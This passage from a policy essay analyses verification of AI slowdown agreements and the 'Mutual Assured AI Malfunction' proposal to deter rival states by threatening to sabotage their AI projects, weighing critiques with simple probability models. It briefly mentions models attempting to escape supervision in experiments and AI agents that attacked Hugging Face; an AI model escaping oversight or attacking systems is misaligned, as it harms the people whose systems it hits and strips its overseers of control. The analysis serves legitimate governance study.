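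Detection also protects the honest state, which gets 1 instead of 0 if it discovers its rival's secret race in time. With both effects included, slowing is worthwhile when p is at least (1 − d)/(3d). If inspectors would catch half of all secret races in time, slowing is worthwhile for a state that thinks its rival is at least 33% likely to keep its word. If they would catch 80%, the threshold falls to about 8%.

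Detecting cheating in time is the hard part of an agreement to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* warns that there is little time to act, and quotes Anthropic's view that a slowdown would require developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a cheater could pull far ahead within months, so an inspection that uncovered a secret project after a year would be of little use to the honest state.

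The best evidence on whether inspectors could detect violations of a slowdown agreement would come from trials. One country could hide training runs of known size among its own data centres and measure how many a visiting team finds and how quickly. Evaluators embedded in AI companies offer a smaller test. If they can tell whether a company has broken a speed limit on automated research, inspectors might eventually do the same abroad. If they can't, even with an employee's access, foreign inspectors with less access have little chance.

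### What would show that racing buys safety

A lead makes AI safer only if it is long enough and the leader uses it for safety work. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the strongest closed models by about four months. If China as a whole is that close, the United States could slow down for only about four months before losing its lead. The true gap may be longer, and chip controls may widen it, but supporters of racing have to show that it can reach a year.

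Advocates of racing also have to show that companies would use a lead over China to improve safety. The leading American developers compete with each other as well as with China, so a national lead does not by itself let any of them slow down. If the gap with China widened and American developers responded by testing for longer or moving computing power to safety research, that would be good evidence for racing. If they kept the same pace because Anthropic and OpenAI feared each other, the lead would not have improved safety. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on something like Amodei's coordination among democratic developers, even if China never signs an agreement.

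Evidence about accidents could change the choice for both governments. Beijing can easily dismiss a warning from an American company that also supports chip controls, and Washington could just as easily dismiss a Chinese warning. An experiment that specialists from both countries can repeat would be harder to ignore. If researchers in each country trained models under the same conditions and found the same attempts to escape supervision, each government would know what the other had seen. The planned exchange on testing methods might be a modest start if the two sides go on to compare results.

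## Deterring rival states by threatening to sabotage their AI projects

A state that doesn't trust its rival to slow down and doesn't expect to win a race can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this approach and was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should discourage it from trying.

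### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that even nuclear-armed rivals might be unable to resist it.
2. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully. If it lost control of its AI, they would be in danger as well.
3. Rivals are able to interfere. Frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, security at most developers is weak, and the supply of chips is fragile.
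4. Rivals will therefore act before the project succeeds, and a government that foresees this will hold back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors offer this both as a prediction and as advice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and estimates the probability of the prediction, assuming the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The product is about 25%. Raising each estimate by ten points would bring it to 39%, so the prediction can easily fail even if every step is more likely than not.

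A state would first spy on a rival's AI project, then covertly interfere with its training, then openly attack it through computer networks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop and negotiate.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep this process from getting out of hand. The last column of the table is a judgment.

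| Measure | Danger it should reduce | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in advance how sabotage would escalate | A rival mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war | The rival may not believe the explanation |
| Say which projects would provoke sabotage | A state crosses a line it did not know about | AI projects become dangerous gradually |
| Build large data centres far from cities | Civilian deaths | A less deadly attack is easier to order |
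| Avoid heavily protecting AI projects against sabotage | Missiles become the only effective threat | Thieves can get in too |
| Let rivals verify what data centres are doing | Attacks on harmless projects | Rivals have to admit inspectors or trust their devices |

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation, which keeps dangerous AI from terrorists, and competitiveness, which keeps a country from falling behind. Deterrence conflicts with nonproliferation because it requires developers to leave their projects open to disruption by a rival superpower, while nonproliferation requires them to guard their models' weights against theft. A developer would need defences that stop a criminal gang but not the Chinese or American intelligence services. This would be difficult because a gang can buy or steal a state's methods.

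### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To delay or destroy an AI project |
| When it would act | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival gains a decisive advantage |
| How visible the trigger is | Missile launches are visible and usually traceable | Progress is gradual, partly secret and hard to interpret |
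| Whether the threat survives the rival's first move | Yes, because enough weapons would survive to strike back | Perhaps not, because superintelligence might block the sabotage |
| What the other side gives up by complying | An attack that would be suicidal anyway | A technology it badly wants |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, test deterrence by sabotage against seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that it fails four, including a clear trigger and a shared understanding of the rules, and that the other three are in doubt.

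Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are wrong to judge sabotage by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, but sabotage is pre-emptive, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that acts first does not need weapons that can survive an attack. It also does not need to identify an attacker, because a developer that fears sabotage may hold back regardless of who might carry it out.

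This reply removes the requirement that the ability to retaliate survive, but it makes the visibility problem worse, because a state that pre-empts acts on a forecast rather than on an event that has already happened.

Attribution also still matters to the victim, which has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, China could have spent the ten days before OpenAI's disclosure believing that the United States had begun a sabotage campaign.

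### How often an alarm would be wrong

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. Counting chips and data centres misses better algorithms, which may matter as much. American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's cheaply developed R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to interpret, and intelligence services would have to watch many laboratories and sites. Spying can also raise tensions, since a spy who can measure a project's progress may be able to steal its results.

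Arnold worries that the United States might attack after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or do nothing because it missed a new kind of model.

An example shows how common the first error could be. Suppose intelligence services assess 200 suspected projects, 5% of which are close to giving a state dominance. They flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest.

| | Close to dominance | Not close | Total |
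|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| All projects | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 flags, about 30%, are correct. Most flags from a misuse filter are false for the same reason, but unlike a company that has refused a harmless request, a government that has attacked the wrong data centre cannot put its mistake right.

Waiting for a second sign would reduce the number of harmless projects flagged. If the second sign were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 77% of the projects with both signs would be dangerous. But the services would then miss 36% of the dangerous projects instead of 20%, and the signs may not be independent, since two agencies that both count chips may make the same mistake. Inspections could work better. If they cut the share of harmless projects flagged from 10% to 1%, 81% of flagged projects would be dangerous, and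 the services would still miss 20% of the dangerous ones.

Whether a state should act on a flag depends on what it fears. Suppose the state values mutual restraint at 4, domination by a rival at 0, and war at −20. If sabotage starts a war with probability w, and otherwise stops the project and restores restraint, its average value is 4 − 24w.

If the state is certain that the project would lead to domination, sabotage is worthwhile as long as w, the risk that it starts a war, is below about 17%. If the state has only a warning that is right 30% of the time, the limit falls to about 5%, because most projects that trigger the warning are harmless and doing nothing is worth about 2.8. But if the state thinks domination is as bad as war, the limit after the same warning rises to 30%. A government that fears domination this much could accept a 25% risk of war because of a warning that is probably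 wrong.

The fear can also reinforce itself. Arnold points out that a state close to superintelligence might expect an attack and decide to strike first, and that its rival would know this.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Michael Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The threat is not credible, they argue, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could also prevent the attack. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

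Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also questioned the incentive to give up a project. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

The game from the previous section can test this objection. Both states get 4 if both hold back. Suppose that a state that races gets V if its project succeeds and 4 − c if sabotage stops it, where c is whatever it loses beyond the project, such as money already spent. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth V(1 − s) + (4 − c)s on average. Holding back is at least as good once s reaches

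(V − 4) / (V − 4 + c)

| Value of winning (V) | No extra loss (c = 0) | Small extra loss (c = 1) | Large extra loss (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 86% | 67% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The RAND objection that only certain sabotage deters applies to the column with no extra loss. It is too strong, because a state that races has usually spent more and frightened its neighbours more than one that held back, so it is worse off if its project is sabotaged. The bottom row shows a more serious problem. MAIM is based on the premise that superintelligence is an enormous prize, and the larger the prize, the closer to certain sabotage has to be to deter a state from racing.

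The table also assumes that the state making the threat limits its own AI projects. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing its own, the United States would gain little from restraint. Delaney thinks such one-sided sabotage would probably lead the United States to escalate, but that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself.

Nuclear strategy offers a partial answer to the problem of making such threats credible. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg column republished by Channel NewsAsia in September 2026, Kluth recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly promise to strike one, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Likewise, a state could deter a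 rival with minor sabotage that might escalate, even if nobody believes it would deliberately start a war. But the threat works only because the danger of an unintended war is real.

### What the defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. They say governments would spy, misjudge one another and consider attacking even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that communication and verification would make these reactions more predictable. This is their best argument, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives it some support by describing mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. It adds that stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

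They name one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a fleet of AI systems does research on better AI without people. They also think precise lines are not always necessary. The United States has indicated that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague lines deter, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

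The threshold they chose also looks less clear in 2026 than when they proposed it. In September, Amodei already cited recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down, although people still direct the research at his company. If the automated share of research grows month by month, a rival has to decide how large a share should trigger sabotage. Washington and Beijing could use their new dialogue to discuss that threshold.

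Hendrycks and Khoja expect most recursions to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. But if AI let a developer do ten years of research in one, a rival four months behind would lag by more than three years of research at today's speed. Mazarr doubts that such a lead would quickly turn into power, because factories have to make new products and scientists have to check discoveries in the physical world.

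Finally, they argue that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection, and if it protected its project heavily while refusing to talk, its rivals would know it was hostile. The first point is sound, but the second is doubtful because a developer also has good reasons to protect its models against thieves and terrorists, as the nonproliferation part of the same strategy requires.

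### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up its intelligence work and AI investment. Above all, it would strengthen its society against AI-enabled attacks and protect its data centres by hiding, dispersing and duplicating them. He thinks the true lesson of the Cold War is that peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

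*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

These strategies would be much less provocative if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. If a sudden leap is possible, they have a serious weakness. Dispersing and hiding a data centre makes it safer from attack, but a rival then cannot tell whether it is part of a secret bid for dominance. Dispersal would also undermine the inspections needed to enforce a limit on computing power. Neither strategy restricts the pace of development, so neither directly gives researchers more time to prevent accidents.

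Protecting AI projects against sabotage but not against missiles could be worse than protecting them fully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone. The mild early steps, meant to give both sides time to negotiate, would no longer work.

### Sabotage as a remedy

MAIM applies deterrence, a misuse remedy, to a structural problem. A state that builds superintelligence out of fear of its rivals differs from a criminal because those rivals might well do the same in its position. MAIM leaves that fear in place and tries to make the consequences of acting on it too severe.

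No one is responsible for limiting AI across borders. Threatening sabotage is attractive mainly because a superpower can do it with its own intelligence services and armed forces, without a treaty or its rival's consent.

The main defect of threatening sabotage is that it gives each state a second reason to hurry. A government would have to worry about an attack on its own AI as well as about its rival's AI. A sabotage force kept on alert would also leave leaders little time to find out whether a warning was true, as the railway mobilization timetables did in 1914.

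Whether the threat is worth this danger depends partly on how hard alignment is. Delaney points out that someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more afraid of nuclear war would not. It also depends on how much a government minds sharing the future with its rival.

The prediction that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects is more convincing than the policy of threatening to do so. A government that plans to race has to account for sabotage, even at Delaney's modest estimate of 25%, and should talk to its rivals about what would provoke them. But a public threat to attack on the basis of secret intelligence is a poor way to prevent war, because a false alarm could start one.

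A threat of sabotage is easier to defend as the last step in enforcing an agreement. If two states had agreed on a limit on training and admitted inspectors, a breach would be defined in advance, false flags would be rarer, and the accused state could answer the evidence before anyone acted. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to such an arrangement. States would be safer if they set up and tested the inspections first.
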